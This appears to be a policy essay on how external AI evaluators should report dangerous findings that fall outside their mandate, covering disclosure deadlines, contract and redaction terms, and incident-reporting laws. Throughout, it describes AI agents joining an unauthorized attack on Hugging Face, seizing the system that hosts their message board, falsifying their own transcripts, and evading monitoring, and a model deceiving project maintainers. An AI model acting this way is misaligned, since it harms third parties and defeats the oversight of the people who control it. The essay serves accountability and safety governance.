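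It is also hard to tell when the developer has fixed the problem. Even for software, Project Zero and vendors often exchanged several messages about whether a flaw counted as fixed, and the new policy no longer depends on the answer. A fix to a model usually only reduces how often the problem occurs. Suppose a new filter cuts the share of dangerous requests that succeed from 60% to 2%. Someone who makes 100 independent attempts still has about an 87% chance (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰) of succeeding at least once. The developer might prevent this by closing the account after a few attempts, so an evaluator has to test the whole system and not just the filter.

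A rival's model may have the same capability, or acquire it soon. If one developer withdraws its model, the public is safer only until another company offers something similar, so several developers may need the same warning. Spectre and Meltdown, design flaws in processors from several manufacturers, are a partial precedent. Project Zero granted an extension for those flaws, allowing 216 days before publication. It granted only ten extensions in 2,103 cases.

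That precedent supports a long delay when a danger is already widespread and a fix is slow, but it is a poor guide to an unreleased model. Billions of processors were in use when researchers found Spectre, so waiting put few additional people at risk. With an unreleased model, the public is exposed when the developer launches it, and a long deadline could easily run out after the launch.

Publishing a finding about a dangerous model also helps people less than publishing a software flaw. A company that learns of an unpatched flaw can switch off the affected feature, but the public has no such defense against a dangerous model.

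### What an AI deadline should be tied to

Suppose an evaluator reports a dangerous capability on 5 March, and the developer plans to release the model on 20 March. A 45-day deadline would expire on 19 April, a month after the public got access. If the deadline were tied to the release, the developer would have to answer within 15 days. If the developer then postponed the release until autumn, it would have more time to retrain the model, and no one else would be worse off.

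But release alone is too narrow a trigger, because an unreleased model can do harm too, as the attack on Hugging Face showed. The deadline should therefore fall before the next step that gives more people access to the model or gives the model more access to the world. Such steps include:

- releasing the model to the public or to a new group of customers
- using it more widely inside the company, or connecting it to more real systems
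- loosening its safeguards
- publishing its weights, which the developer cannot undo

A calendar limit is still necessary, because without one a developer could avoid answering by leaving a model in its current use indefinitely. A model that is already public may also have no next step to wait for. The 30 to 45 days now becoming common in software would be a sensible starting point, though no evidence from AI shows that this length is right. If criminals are already misusing the capability, the seven-day rule for software flaws under attack is a better guide. If an agent is still inside a third party's systems, the evaluator should stop it and call immediately, as a penetration tester would.

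By the deadline, the developer should tell the evaluator in writing whether it will retrain the model, restrict it, withhold it, or accept the risk. If it accepts the risk, it should explain why. Requiring proof that the danger is gone would lead to endless argument. If the developer relies on a new safeguard, the evaluator should be able to retest the model.

If the deadline passes without a decision, the evaluator should be allowed to escalate the finding to a higher or outside authority. Publication should not be automatic, because the public cannot install a patch and the announcement may attract misuse. When several developers share the problem, they need a common announcement date, or the first to announce it will expose the others' users.

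This would not give an evaluator a veto, although developers may object that it lets one hold up a launch with a weak finding in a field it doesn't know. The developer could reply that it had checked the finding and disagreed. The vendors' worry about priorities does apply, however, because an unconfirmed finding with a deadline could draw staff away from a confirmed danger that has no deadline. Silvanovich accepts that vendors may treat poor reports differently, and developers should have the same freedom. Their first reply to an unconfirmed finding could be a plan for checking it, provided that the check finishes before the model's access grows.

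This kind of deadline also depends on information that only the developer has. Launch dates move, and evaluators seldom hear about changes in internal use. The contract would have to require the developer to warn the evaluator before each step on the list, even after testing has ended. Otherwise the evaluator may not learn that the deadline has passed until the developer issues a press release.

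## What evaluation agreements allow evaluators to say

An evaluator that finds an unexpected danger would have to break its agreement with the developer to warn outsiders, unless the agreement allows such warnings. Most of these agreements are secret, but OpenAI has published excerpts from its contracts and METR describes the main terms of its work in its reports, so outsiders can see how some agreements would treat a finding nobody asked for.

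The terms that matter most are these:

- The definition of confidential information settles whether a finding is secret from the moment the evaluator makes it.
- Limits on subject and dates settle whether the evaluator may pursue a finding or put it in the report.
- A right of review lets the developer see a report before publication. If the developer also has to approve the report, it can block it.
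- A power to redact lets the developer remove particular passages.
- Payment and continued access affect whether an evaluator will risk annoying the developer by using the rights it has.

### OpenAI's contract terms

OpenAI published its contract excerpts in November 2025 and called them illustrative, so individual contracts may differ. OpenAI says it reviews and approves evaluators' publications to protect confidential information and check the facts.

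Suppose a firm is testing an unreleased OpenAI model for hacking ability and finds that the model also gives expert help with growing a dangerous virus. Under the excerpts, the firm may use its own work for research and academic publication, but it needs OpenAI's written approval before "any publication or disclosure". Disclosure covers much more than papers and blog posts, so the firm would also need approval to phone a government biosecurity office about what it found.

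The firm would be free to publish only some of its results once the model launched. One excerpt treats a model's output as confidential if OpenAI has not released that version by the time the evaluator wants to publish. OpenAI does not release helpful-only versions to the public, so results from them could stay confidential long after the launch.

Another excerpt, which seems to come from a different type of agreement, is less strict. Confidentiality lasts two years, except for trade secrets, and researchers may publish non-commercial work on any publicly available version of the technology. A researcher under these terms could wait for the launch, look for the same danger in the public product and publish the findings. But the product's safeguards may hide the danger, and the warning would come too late to affect the launch.

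The same excerpt allows disclosures that a law or court order requires, provided that the evaluator tries to limit them and lets OpenAI take part in the proceedings. This exception would not cover an evaluator that wanted to warn somebody voluntarily. None of the excerpts has an exception for emergencies. In one of them, the terms of the agreement are also confidential, so an evaluator that had to leave something out of a report could not say which rule required the omission.

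Developers have a fair reason to review reports, since an evaluator may get facts wrong or include details that would help an attacker or a competitor. But the excerpts do not limit OpenAI's approval to accuracy and confidentiality, and they set no deadline for its answer. OpenAI lists reports by METR, Apollo Research and Irregular that came out after its review, so it does approve some reports. The list does not show how often OpenAI has refused approval or what evaluators removed to get it.

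### The agreement behind the Hugging Face investigation

In late July 2026 METR proposed a way for outsiders to investigate misbehavior by AI agents. The investigators would need to run every model involved, read complete transcripts and interview staff, and a full investigation could take weeks or months, as The Decoder reported. METR also suggested narrower investigations that could give the public basic facts sooner. Its work at OpenAI, which began on 29 July, was one of these narrower investigations.

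OpenAI's agreement with METR and Redwood Research covered seven questions. METR's answers describe, among other things, the order of events, how the agents worked together, why they joined an attack they recognized as outside their tasks, and how they tampered with their own transcripts. OpenAI limited the period covered to 26 June through 13 July. The agreement left out earlier incidents during training, the later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, the company's investigation, and its plans to fix the problem.

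These exclusions made it harder to find out whether the attack on Hugging Face was part of a wider pattern. Some of the records METR received continued past 13 July, but METR ended all its graphs at that date because later activity was out of scope. The graphs show the agents' activity falling sharply on the last day, and readers cannot tell what happened next, although the investigators had some of the data.

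METR did mention that by 20 July agents had gained control of the system hosting their message board, because this affected how far it could trust its evidence. Evaluators can often justify including an out-of-scope fact for this reason. A team testing hacking ability that came across dangerous advice about biological viruses could not, because the advice has no bearing on a hacking score.

The agreement was more flexible about time. OpenAI first planned for the investigators to spend two days on its premises, then invited them back twice after METR questioned how complete the transcripts were. But METR does not report having any right to the extra days.

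OpenAI agreed at the outset that the investigators could describe the scope and terms of their work in general terms. It could redact any other non-public information. Almost everything the investigators learned was non-public, so OpenAI could have removed most of the report. METR gives several examples of what it limited to protect its intellectual property:

- METR's private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages from the agents' written reasoning. OpenAI allowed thirty in the public version, and METR paraphrased some of the others, marking each paraphrase with curly brackets.
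- OpenAI removed some numerical details.
- It also removed part of the name of a leading agent, which appears in the report as "PHASEONE[big]".

The missing name hardly matters, but the paraphrases matter more because readers need the agent's exact words to judge whether it meant to deceive anyone.

OpenAI's comments also went beyond confidential details, and METR changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone in response. OpenAI then published its own report, which drew partly on METR's investigation. METR had not seen OpenAI's report beforehand, and the agreement did not cover checking it, so METR's involvement is not an endorsement of OpenAI's account.

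### What a redaction statement can reveal

In a redaction statement, an evaluator says whether the developer removed anything important to the report's conclusions. In the Hugging Face case, METR stated that OpenAI had "redacted no additional information that was important to our conclusions" beyond what the report noted.

When OpenAI wanted to remove something, METR tried to agree with the company on wording that would tell readers what was missing. The statement covers cases where METR considered the missing information important and they could not agree on how to describe it.

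Suppose a draft names a company computer system that an agent used. OpenAI could remove the name, METR could write "an internal system", and readers would lose little. Now suppose OpenAI removed a finding that nobody had been monitoring the agents, and rejected every description METR proposed. METR would have to disclose at the top of the report that something important was missing. Readers would know to be careful with the conclusions, even without knowing what was missing, and journalists or politicians could ask questions. A developer that wants to avoid such a notice has a reason to accept one of the descriptions.

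This protection fails for most findings outside the evaluator's mandate, because the statement covers only information important to the evaluator's conclusions. If METR's investigators had noticed that one of OpenAI's models gave expert advice on growing a virus, that would not have affected their conclusions about the hacking, so OpenAI could have removed every mention of it without making the statement false.

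A redaction statement also depends on the evaluator's judgment of what is important, and METR had set a relatively high bar for objecting to redactions in its Frontier Risk Report a few months earlier. The statement cannot cover information that the evaluator never received, so it would not have revealed the gaps in OpenAI's first set of transcripts. An evaluator may also leave out a passage because it expects the developer to object, leaving the developer nothing to redact. If a developer blocks a whole report, the public sees neither the report nor the statement.

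METR has also checked developers' redactions of their own reports. In October 2025 it compared the full and public versions of a risk report by Anthropic and commented on what the company had removed. In March 2026 it did the same for another Anthropic report, this time judging the redactions against four criteria (METR, 2026). Without such checks, readers have only the company's word that it removed nothing important.

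### How METR's terms have varied

For its Frontier Risk Report of May 2026, METR assessed the risk that AI agents would deliberately cause harm inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The law firm Neal & Leroy (2026) helped METR structure the exercise and negotiate the agreements. METR first wrote a private report for each company. According to METR's summary in Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, the companies could then decide which non-public evidence METR was allowed to disclose, but they had no editorial control over the public report.

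A private report is a good way to disclose an out-of-mandate finding because the evaluator can tell the developer promptly and leave the question of publication for later. But it doesn't warn anyone else who might be in danger.

METR issued a single redaction statement for all the participating companies, but it could not cover a company that had left. The exercise's "silent exit option" suggests that a company could have withdrawn without METR announcing that it had taken part. METR probably needed to offer something like this to persuade companies to join a voluntary pilot. But it means a company could leave after METR had found something embarrassing, and the public would have no way of knowing.

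METR's terms with Anthropic improved during the autumn. In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low. Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it, but made no redactions. METR made minor changes to wording and method that did not alter its conclusions.

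METR's best guess was that the claim was right, but it criticized the evidence. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Readers had to take METR's word for what the examples showed, but they still learned that the withheld evidence was less favorable to Anthropic than the public evidence. Anthropic could have used its veto to prevent this.

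The reviewers had agreed to these terms before Anthropic announced a new arrangement on 15 October. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) described giving a METR team "employee-like access" and committed to METR publishing the results of its risk assessments. Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that the team has six members and that Anthropic cannot veto its findings.

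A developer that cannot veto publication may still be able to redact the report. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November. METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and whether any of METR's findings depended significantly on the redacted material. METR concluded that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models had been low, but that the company had plausibly already crossed its own early-warning threshold.

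A separate agreement covers the investigation of Anthropic's hacking incidents. Anthropic announced the agreement on 9 September in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). METR may read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's staff may share confidential information with METR. The agreement runs for eight weeks, and the two sides can extend it. Anthropic intends to give METR as much time as METR thinks it needs.

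These terms are much better suited to unexpected findings than OpenAI's were. An investigator who sees something odd in August's records can follow it into September's, and can ask an engineer about it without the engineer breaking any rules. But allowing staff to talk to METR does not by itself allow METR to publish what they tell it, and Anthropic's announcement does not explain what METR may publish.

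METR does not appear to have published this investigation yet. Eight weeks from the announcement would have ended in early November, but METR's *Updates* listed no report on the incidents as of 23 November. That is weak evidence, because the list also omits the Hugging Face investigation, which METR did publish. The two sides may have extended the work.

| METR's work | What the agreement let METR examine | What the developer could do to the public report |
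|---|---|---|
| Frontier Risk Report, May 2026 | Internal models and non-public evidence at four companies, from 16 February to 16 March | Withhold non-public evidence, but not edit |
| Hugging Face investigation, August 2026 | Seven questions about 26 June to 13 July | Redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms |
| Review of Anthropic's misalignment claims, October 2026 | Anthropic's internal risk report | Veto the review or redact any part of it |
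| Review of Anthropic's claims on automated research, November 2026 | A private version of the risk report and extensive other data | Redact non-public information; METR could disclose that it had |
| Investigation of Anthropic's incidents, agreed by September 2026 | Transcripts beyond the incident period and interviews with staff, for eight weeks or longer | Not public |

### METR's own confidentiality rules

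An evaluator's own rules can restrict its staff further. METR uses codenames for unreleased models to hide the developer too, so even researchers who know which company made a model call the company, for example, the "playful-panda lab". New staff practice deflecting sensitive questions in mock conversations, and METR warns them not to bet in public prediction markets on topics they may have inside knowledge of.

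METR staff may make specific comparisons from public information, such as that one company's model scored higher than another's. They should avoid sweeping statements, such as that no company is close to having some ability, except in official communications. This leaves decisions about sensitive disclosures to the organization rather than to individual researchers, which is sensible because METR could lose access to a model over one careless remark.

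A researcher who notices a danger outside the project's scope needs someone inside the organization to tell. METR's public summary of its rules describes a dedicated channel for staff to report possible lapses in confidentiality but no similar channel for reporting dangers, although the full policy may have one. Evaluators could create one without asking any developer for permission, by clearing one senior person to hear about every project and decide who else needs to know. That person could notice when two separate teams had seen the same problem in rival models, which neither team could discover alone.

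### Whether evaluators are independent on these terms

Critics of the Hugging Face investigation argue that it was not independent. OpenAI chose the questions and dates, supplied the evidence, and could remove anything from the report. It could also decline to invite METR next time. These critics say the company got credit for an outside investigation while keeping control of the result. Some compare this unfavorably with the US National Transportation Safety Board, a government agency that can investigate an accident without the airline's invitation. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) found similar doubts about the independence of the field as a whole.

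METR replies that harsh treatment could deter companies from inviting outsiders at all. In a footnote to its report, it acknowledges that it was "consciously aware" of this risk during the investigation. The concern affected its judgment calls in drafting, editing and negotiating redactions. METR still stands by its substantive claims and considers the investigation a strong precedent.

This reply has considerable merit. OpenAI was not obliged to invite METR. If METR had insisted on full editorial freedom and OpenAI had refused, the public would have had only the company's own account. Instead, the public learned from outsiders that about 1,200 agents had used the unauthorized message board and that roughly 700 had joined the attack. METR's position has also improved since it first tested GPT-4 and Claude, when it worked entirely under nondisclosure agreements and had no right to tell outsiders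 what it found.

The problem with METR's reply is that it applies to every unwelcome finding, and most strongly to the worst ones. An evaluator that weighs a company's goodwill each time it drafts a sentence has no clear point at which to stop making concessions. The two sides would do better to agree in advance on the kinds of finding the evaluator will always disclose. The developer would then have less reason to treat such a disclosure as a betrayal, and the evaluator would have less to weigh.

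METR's published criticism of Anthropic is evidence that a dependent evaluator can still be candid. In May 2026, five months before the new arrangement, METR (2026) concluded that one of Anthropic's risk assessments did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other things, it objected that a staff survey had too small a sample and used questions that were too coarse. Anthropic kept working with METR and gave it more access. But Anthropic had invited METR to criticize that report. A developer might respond less favorably to an evaluator that announced a danger it had not been asked about, and none of METR's published reviews tests this.

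Evaluators can more easily reduce their dependence on developers for money than for access to models. METR announced in August that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, and it takes no fee from the companies it assesses. But Accenture will evaluate Anthropic as a paid partner, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years (Anthropic, *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation*, 2026). Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) points out that Anthropic thinks pooled or government funding would be better. Pooled funding would protect the income of an evaluator that upset one developer, but that developer could still refuse it access to the next model.

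### What a clause for unexpected findings should specify

Evaluators are likely to make more findings outside their mandate as their access grows. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that evaluators need the same access as employees, because tests of a finished model cannot catch problems that arise earlier in its development. Apollo Research has an interest in this argument because it is preparing to do such work, but the Hugging Face attack supports the argument. An evaluator who works inside a company will see training runs, safety decisions and broken monitoring systems that no list of test questions covers.

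The rules have not caught up. When Anthropic announced its partnership with Accenture in September, it expected embedded evaluators to be able to report incidents, but acknowledged that there were no standards for how they should report what they find. None of the terms that OpenAI, Anthropic and METR have made public includes a clause for serious findings outside the mandate. Such a clause would have to specify the following:

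1. **Which findings it covers.** A phrase such as "serious risks" invites an argument at the worst possible time. A short list is safer: substantial help with weapons that could kill many people, unauthorized action on outside systems, deception that makes test results unreliable, and evidence that a safeguard the developer relies on is not working. The clause should apply however the evaluator learned of the problem, including from a chance remark.
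2. **How sure the evaluator must be.** If records show a model inside a stranger's computer, the evaluator should be able to act on them immediately. For a dangerous capability, it should first have a qualified specialist confirm the result, and the clause should allow the specialist to see the evidence under the same duty of confidentiality.
3. **Whom the evaluator may tell without asking.** The clause should name at least two people at the developer, one of them outside the team that built the model. It should also allow the evaluator to contact the owner of any system the model has entered, and a named government office.
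4. **What it may tell them.** The recipient needs enough to act on. The owner of a hacked server needs to know when the model got in, by what route and what it touched, but not how the developer trained the model.
5. **How long the developer has to comment.** An emergency warning should not have to wait. For other notices, the developer might get three working days to correct errors and remove details that would help an attacker. If it does not answer in time, the evaluator may go ahead. The developer should not be able to remove the fact that a finding exists.
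6. **What the evaluator may pass to other clients.** An evaluator that finds a fault in a test environment it uses for several developers should be able to warn all of them without naming the one whose model exposed it.
7. **What the developer may not do in response.** It should not end the engagement, withhold payment or cut off access to the model because the evaluator used the clause.

The redaction statement should also cover serious findings outside the agreed scope. An evaluator could write, "The developer removed no serious finding, whether or not it fell within the agreed scope." If other evaluators routinely included this sentence, its absence would suggest that the evaluator could not truthfully write it. Both sides should also be free to publish the agreement's disclosure clause, so that outsiders can see what the evaluator was allowed to disclose and judge how much to infer when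 it reports nothing.

Under this clause, the firm that found dangerous virology advice during a hacking test could show the transcript to a biologist the same day. If the biologist confirmed the danger, the firm would notify both contacts at the developer, who would have three working days to comment. After that, the firm could, without approval, tell the named government office that the model had shown a dangerous ability, which version had shown it and who had checked the finding. The firm would have no right to publish the transcript.

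The clause should have a closed list of serious findings and limit who can be told about them, because developers may worry that an evaluator could label almost anything serious to escape its duty of confidentiality. It permits a few private warnings and leaves the ordinary rules in place for everything else. A developer would keep its right to take action against an evaluator that used the clause in bad faith.

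The ban on retaliation will be the hardest part to enforce. A developer can follow the agreement and then hire a different evaluator for the next model, giving no reason or a false one. A longer contract, such as one covering all of a developer's major releases for two years, would help because the evaluator would not have to win the work again right after reporting bad news. If the main evaluators all insisted on the same clause, a developer could not avoid it by switching from one to another.

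## Telling affected people, governments and the public

Once an evaluator has told the developer about a serious finding, it may still have to warn people outside both organizations. It should usually start with those directly affected, because a company with an intruder in its systems, for example, can change its passwords the same day. Next come government offices, which can investigate, and then rival developers, which can check their own models. The public should usually come last, because most people can do little with the news. The main exception is harm to people the evaluator cannot identify. If a model has published malicious software and strangers have installed it, a public notice may be the only way to reach them.

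### People who are being harmed

The owner of an attacked system first needs to know whether the attack is over and what to check. The evaluator's logs should show which accounts and files the model used, and whether it left any software or new accounts behind. The evaluator should also tell the owner what the model copied, because the test records may now contain the owner's passwords or customer data. The evaluator and owner can then decide whether to delete that material or keep it as evidence.

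A stranger's email about an attack by an AI model looks like a scam. The evaluator can make its warning easier to verify by giving a phone number that also appears on its website, or by asking the company that hosts the victim's system to pass the message on. Hosting companies can also reach people whose names the evaluator doesn't know, as GitHub did after AISI's incident.

If the evaluator and the developer each expect the other to call the victim, neither may do so. Whichever of them holds the logs should call, because the victim will ask questions that only someone with the logs can answer.

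Warning some companies about a dangerous capability could be useful even before it has harmed anyone. Firms that make DNA to order, for example, could screen their orders more carefully if they knew what to look for. An evaluator would struggle to judge which of these firms can keep the information secret, so it should let a government office that already works with them decide which ones to warn.

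### A 2024 proposal for reporting dangerous capabilities

A June 2024 proposal for "coordinated disclosure of dual-use capabilities" set out how such news could reach the right part of the US government. Dual-use capabilities can serve attackers or defenders. The proposal took its definition from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. That definition covers abilities that seriously threaten security or public health, such as making it much easier for non-experts to build a biological weapon, automating powerful cyberattacks, or evading human control through deception.

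The process would work like this:

1. A finder sees evidence of the capability. The finder may be the developer, an outside evaluator or an independent researcher.
2. An outside finder can tell the developer through a published procedure for such reports, and the developer follows a response plan that it prepared in advance.
3. The finder or the developer sends the evidence to a coordinator, an office within the government that Congress would choose. Some reports would be compulsory and others voluntary. The coordinator would also work on clearer legal terms for people who report from outside government.
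4. The coordinator picks out the important reports and passes them to working groups of government agencies, each with a lead agency.
5. The agencies analyze the danger and respond to it, if possible before the public learns of the capability.

In one of the proposal's two examples, an unreleased model turns out to be very good at hacking. The government and AI developers then use that ability to protect critical infrastructure before attackers have it. In the other example, someone improves a freely available biological design tool so that it helps people design pathogens. Nobody can recall every copy, so governments track the technology and gradually develop countermeasures.

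This process would give evaluators one place to send an unexpected finding. A firm that came across dangerous virology advice during a hacking test would not have to work out which agency deals with viruses. The coordinator might also notice that three evaluators had seen the same ability in three companies' models.

The proposal assumes that reliable tests for these capabilities exist and will improve. That assumption is weakest for accidental findings, because the evaluator has usually not prepared a test for them. The process also needs an agreed definition of a dangerous capability, and many of the experts interviewed for the proposal thought existing definitions were too vague. If the definition is vague, companies may report almost everything to protect themselves and overwhelm the coordinator, or they may withhold reports because they are unsure that the law protects them.

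The agencies must also be able to act usefully on a warning. They probably can for hacking, where they can find and repair weak systems. This is less certain for deception, and according to the proposal, no part of government is clearly responsible for some newer dangers of that kind.

As of December 2026, no government appears to have built the whole process. When President Trump revoked the 2023 order in January 2025, he also ended the federal reporting requirement that the proposal was meant to strengthen. Some parts of the process exist separately: AISI and CAISI can examine a dangerous capability, CISA runs a platform for software flaws, and California has an office that receives reports of AI incidents. But an evaluator with a confirmed finding about viruses still has no official route from its own staff to the responsible agency.

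### What developers must report

California, New York and the EU have each set rules on reporting serious AI incidents. California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) has been in force since January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act got its final form in March 2026 and takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a summary by the law firm Wiley Rein. The Act's wording is in New York State Senate's *S. 8828*. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents without undue delay. The EU deadlines below come from the July 2025 text of the EU's code of practice, which is voluntary.

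| Rules | Who must report | To whom | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovering the incident |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | The same developers, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours after concluding, or having good reason to believe, that an incident has occurred |
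| EU code of practice | Companies that have signed it, for their most capable models | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |

Both states also require developers to tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

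Under all three sets of rules, the duty to report falls on the developer. An outside evaluator has no such duty because it did not train the model. But its notice to the developer can start the developer's reporting period. In New York, the 72 hours begin when the developer learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, and an evaluator's email could easily provide that information. The evaluator should date its notice, keep proof of delivery, and ask whether the developer considers the event reportable.

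An evaluator may also report an incident directly to either state through its channel for members of the public. The form must have fields for the date, a short description, the reasons the event qualifies, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of the model. The state offices must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review the public's. Reporting this way doesn't release an evaluator from a confidentiality agreement. SB 53 protects some of a developer's employees who report dangers, but not outside evaluators, and New York's law has no such protections.

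California and New York exempt incident reports from their public records laws and will publish only anonymous summaries, starting in 2027 in California and 2028 in New York. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that the public may never see companies' incident reports. This confidentiality will probably make developers more candid, but outsiders won't be able to check whether a developer described an incident fairly. Neither state's incident-reporting law requires the developer to tell the victim of an attack, although data breach laws may.

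A report made to one state may also not reach other governments. California can pass reports to the federal government, and New York can pass them to other government bodies, but neither has to. In *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, Narayan (2026) suggests that states could exchange confidential reports through a secure platform that financial regulators already use. That would spare an evaluator from reporting the same incident several times.

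Much of this is untested. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that New York's new office did not open registration for large developers until the weeks before the law takes effect. Large developers that fail to report can face penalties of up to $1 million in California and, for repeat violations, up to $3 million in New York.

### Whether a dangerous ability counts as an incident

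A dangerous ability discovered in a test is usually not a reportable incident in either state. Their laws share a definition of a "critical safety incident", which covers four kinds of event:

- Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorized access to a model's weights, and a person dies or is injured as a result.
- A catastrophic risk leads to actual harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and a person dies or is injured as a result.
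- A model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to bring out such behavior.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that one incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The model must also contribute by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading human control.

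Suppose again that a hacking test turns up expert advice on growing a dangerous virus. The finding is very close to the first of those three, but nobody has been harmed, so there is no incident and no duty to report. The 24-hour rule also applies only to incidents. The developer could even argue that the advice falls outside the legal definition of catastrophic risk, which excludes information already available in much the same form from sources other than AI models. The biologist who confirms the finding should therefore record whether the advice is available elsewhere.

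Late amendments narrowed California's definition by limiting some kinds of incident to those that actually result in harm, according to a California Assembly analysis. The effect became clear in 2026, when the state concluded that the attack on Hugging Face did not meet the law's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). The attack injured nobody and caused far less than $1 billion of damage. The fourth kind of incident comes closest, because OpenAI's agents falsified some of their own transcripts, but that kind also requires a materially higher catastrophic risk. The EU code would probably have covered a similar attack under its five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches.

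The fourth kind is also the most likely to cover an evaluator's accidental discovery. If a test is designed to check whether a model will disable its developer's monitoring, and the model does, the result is exempt. If the model does the same thing during an ordinary coding test, the exemption doesn't apply, and the developer may have to report it. But the behavior only qualifies if the model deceives its developer. Mythos 5 used invented people to mislead the volunteers who maintained a software project, not its developer, so that behavior would not seem to qualify.

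Officials and the public can also learn of a dangerous capability through the developer's own disclosures. A large developer in California must publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments before or when it releases a new model. The summary must include the results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. An accidental finding may not count as an assessment, but if the evaluator persuades the developer to follow it up with a formal one, the summary will have to include the result. The law also forbids materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith. That defense would be harder to use if the evaluator had warned the developer in writing.

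Companies that have signed the EU code should send the AI Office a report on the risks of each of their most capable models around the time of release. This report is a better way to disclose a dangerous capability than an incident report, but the developer still writes it.

California may change its rules. In November 2026, state officials recommended wider incident reporting, compulsory independent testing, and a power to order a dangerous model shut down in an emergency, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, also concludes that California needs to ensure enough information about serious incidents reaches the government. Illinois already requires independent audits, unlike California and New York, according to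 DWT's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

None of this would clearly make a dangerous capability reportable. A small amendment could require a developer to tell the state within a few days when an evaluator finds that a model can give expert-level help with a mass-casualty weapon and a qualified specialist confirms the finding. Requiring confirmation would keep out most false alarms. New York's office has the power to add reporting requirements, so it may be able to do this without a new law.

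### Other developers with the same problem

Other developers need different information depending on the problem. If a shared test environment has a fault, they need the dates and a description of the fault so that they can search their own records. If a prompt defeats several companies' safeguards, each company needs the prompt. If one company's model has a dangerous capability, other developers need a way to test their own models much more than they need details about that model.

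Developers in the Frontier Model Forum agreed in 2025 to share information with each other about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. Outside evaluators are not members, so they depend on a developer to pass on their findings.

An evaluator may learn from testing one client's model about a danger that affects another client, while its contracts forbid it to tell that client. It can start by separating facts about its own tools from facts about a client. For example, Irregular's test environment had an open internet connection, which was a fact about its own tools. Irregular could have told each client that past tests might have had internet access and asked them to check their records, without mentioning that anyone's model had attacked a real company.

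Leaving out a client's name may not hide its identity. Suppose an evaluator has two publicly known clients and tells one of them about a problem with "another client's model". The recipient can tell which company is meant. With four clients there would be three candidates, and the timing of the message might narrow them further. It is safer to send every client the same notice at once, including the one whose model revealed the problem, and to word it as a request to check for the problem.

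When an evaluator finds a dangerous capability in one client's model, it can test its other clients' models for the same capability and give each client only its own results. The firm that discovered the virology advice could ask a biologist to write a short set of questions, then run them on every model it tests. This would be easier if each client's contract allowed the extra test and let the evaluator use what it learns to improve its methods. Without the second term, the first client might object that its confidential result had inspired the questions.

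An evaluator should treat a client in direct danger from another client's model like any other victim. For example, if a model under test finds a way into a second client's network, the evaluator should tell that client about the weakness and any intrusion immediately, but usually doesn't need to say which model was responsible.

In other cases even a careful notice would identify the first client. The evaluator can ask that client for permission and set a short deadline for the answer. If the client refuses, a government coordinator of the kind proposed in 2024 could warn the second client without revealing where the information came from. Until such a coordinator exists, the evaluator can do only what its contracts allow.

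### Publishing the danger without the recipe

Publishing a finding can help even though most people cannot protect themselves from a dangerous model. A hospital or bank can reconsider how much access to give the model. Lawmakers can learn that a risk they thought was distant is already here, and other evaluators can look for the same ability in other models. A developer also has more reason to act when customers know about the problem. None of these readers needs instructions that would help someone cause harm.

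Selective disclosure means publishing that a danger exists and how the evaluator assessed it, while withholding details that would help someone cause harm. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* recommends that evaluators publish as much as they safely can, including the purpose of the test, the method, the exact version of the model, the uncertainty in the results and any conflicts of interest. It advises withholding test questions that contain dangerous information, methods for getting around safeguards, and test questions that could enter a later model's training data and make the test unreliable.

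The Canadian institute also recommends different levels of detail for different readers. Developers may need everything, including weaknesses in their safeguards. Governments and other trusted bodies can receive sensitive material under suitable controls. The public should get enough detail to understand the result but not enough to misuse it.

For the virology finding, this could work out as follows:

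| Recipient | What the evaluator shares | What it withholds |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | The full transcript, the settings and the biologist's assessment | Nothing about this model |
| A government biosecurity office | The pathogen, the kind of help the model gave, who can use the model, and the transcript if the office can store it securely | The developer's unrelated secrets |
| Other developers | Questions for testing their own models, through a secure channel | The first model's name and answers |
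| The public | The model version, the broad field, how many attempts succeeded, whether safeguards were on, and who checked the result | The pathogen, the prompts, the answers and any way around the safeguards |

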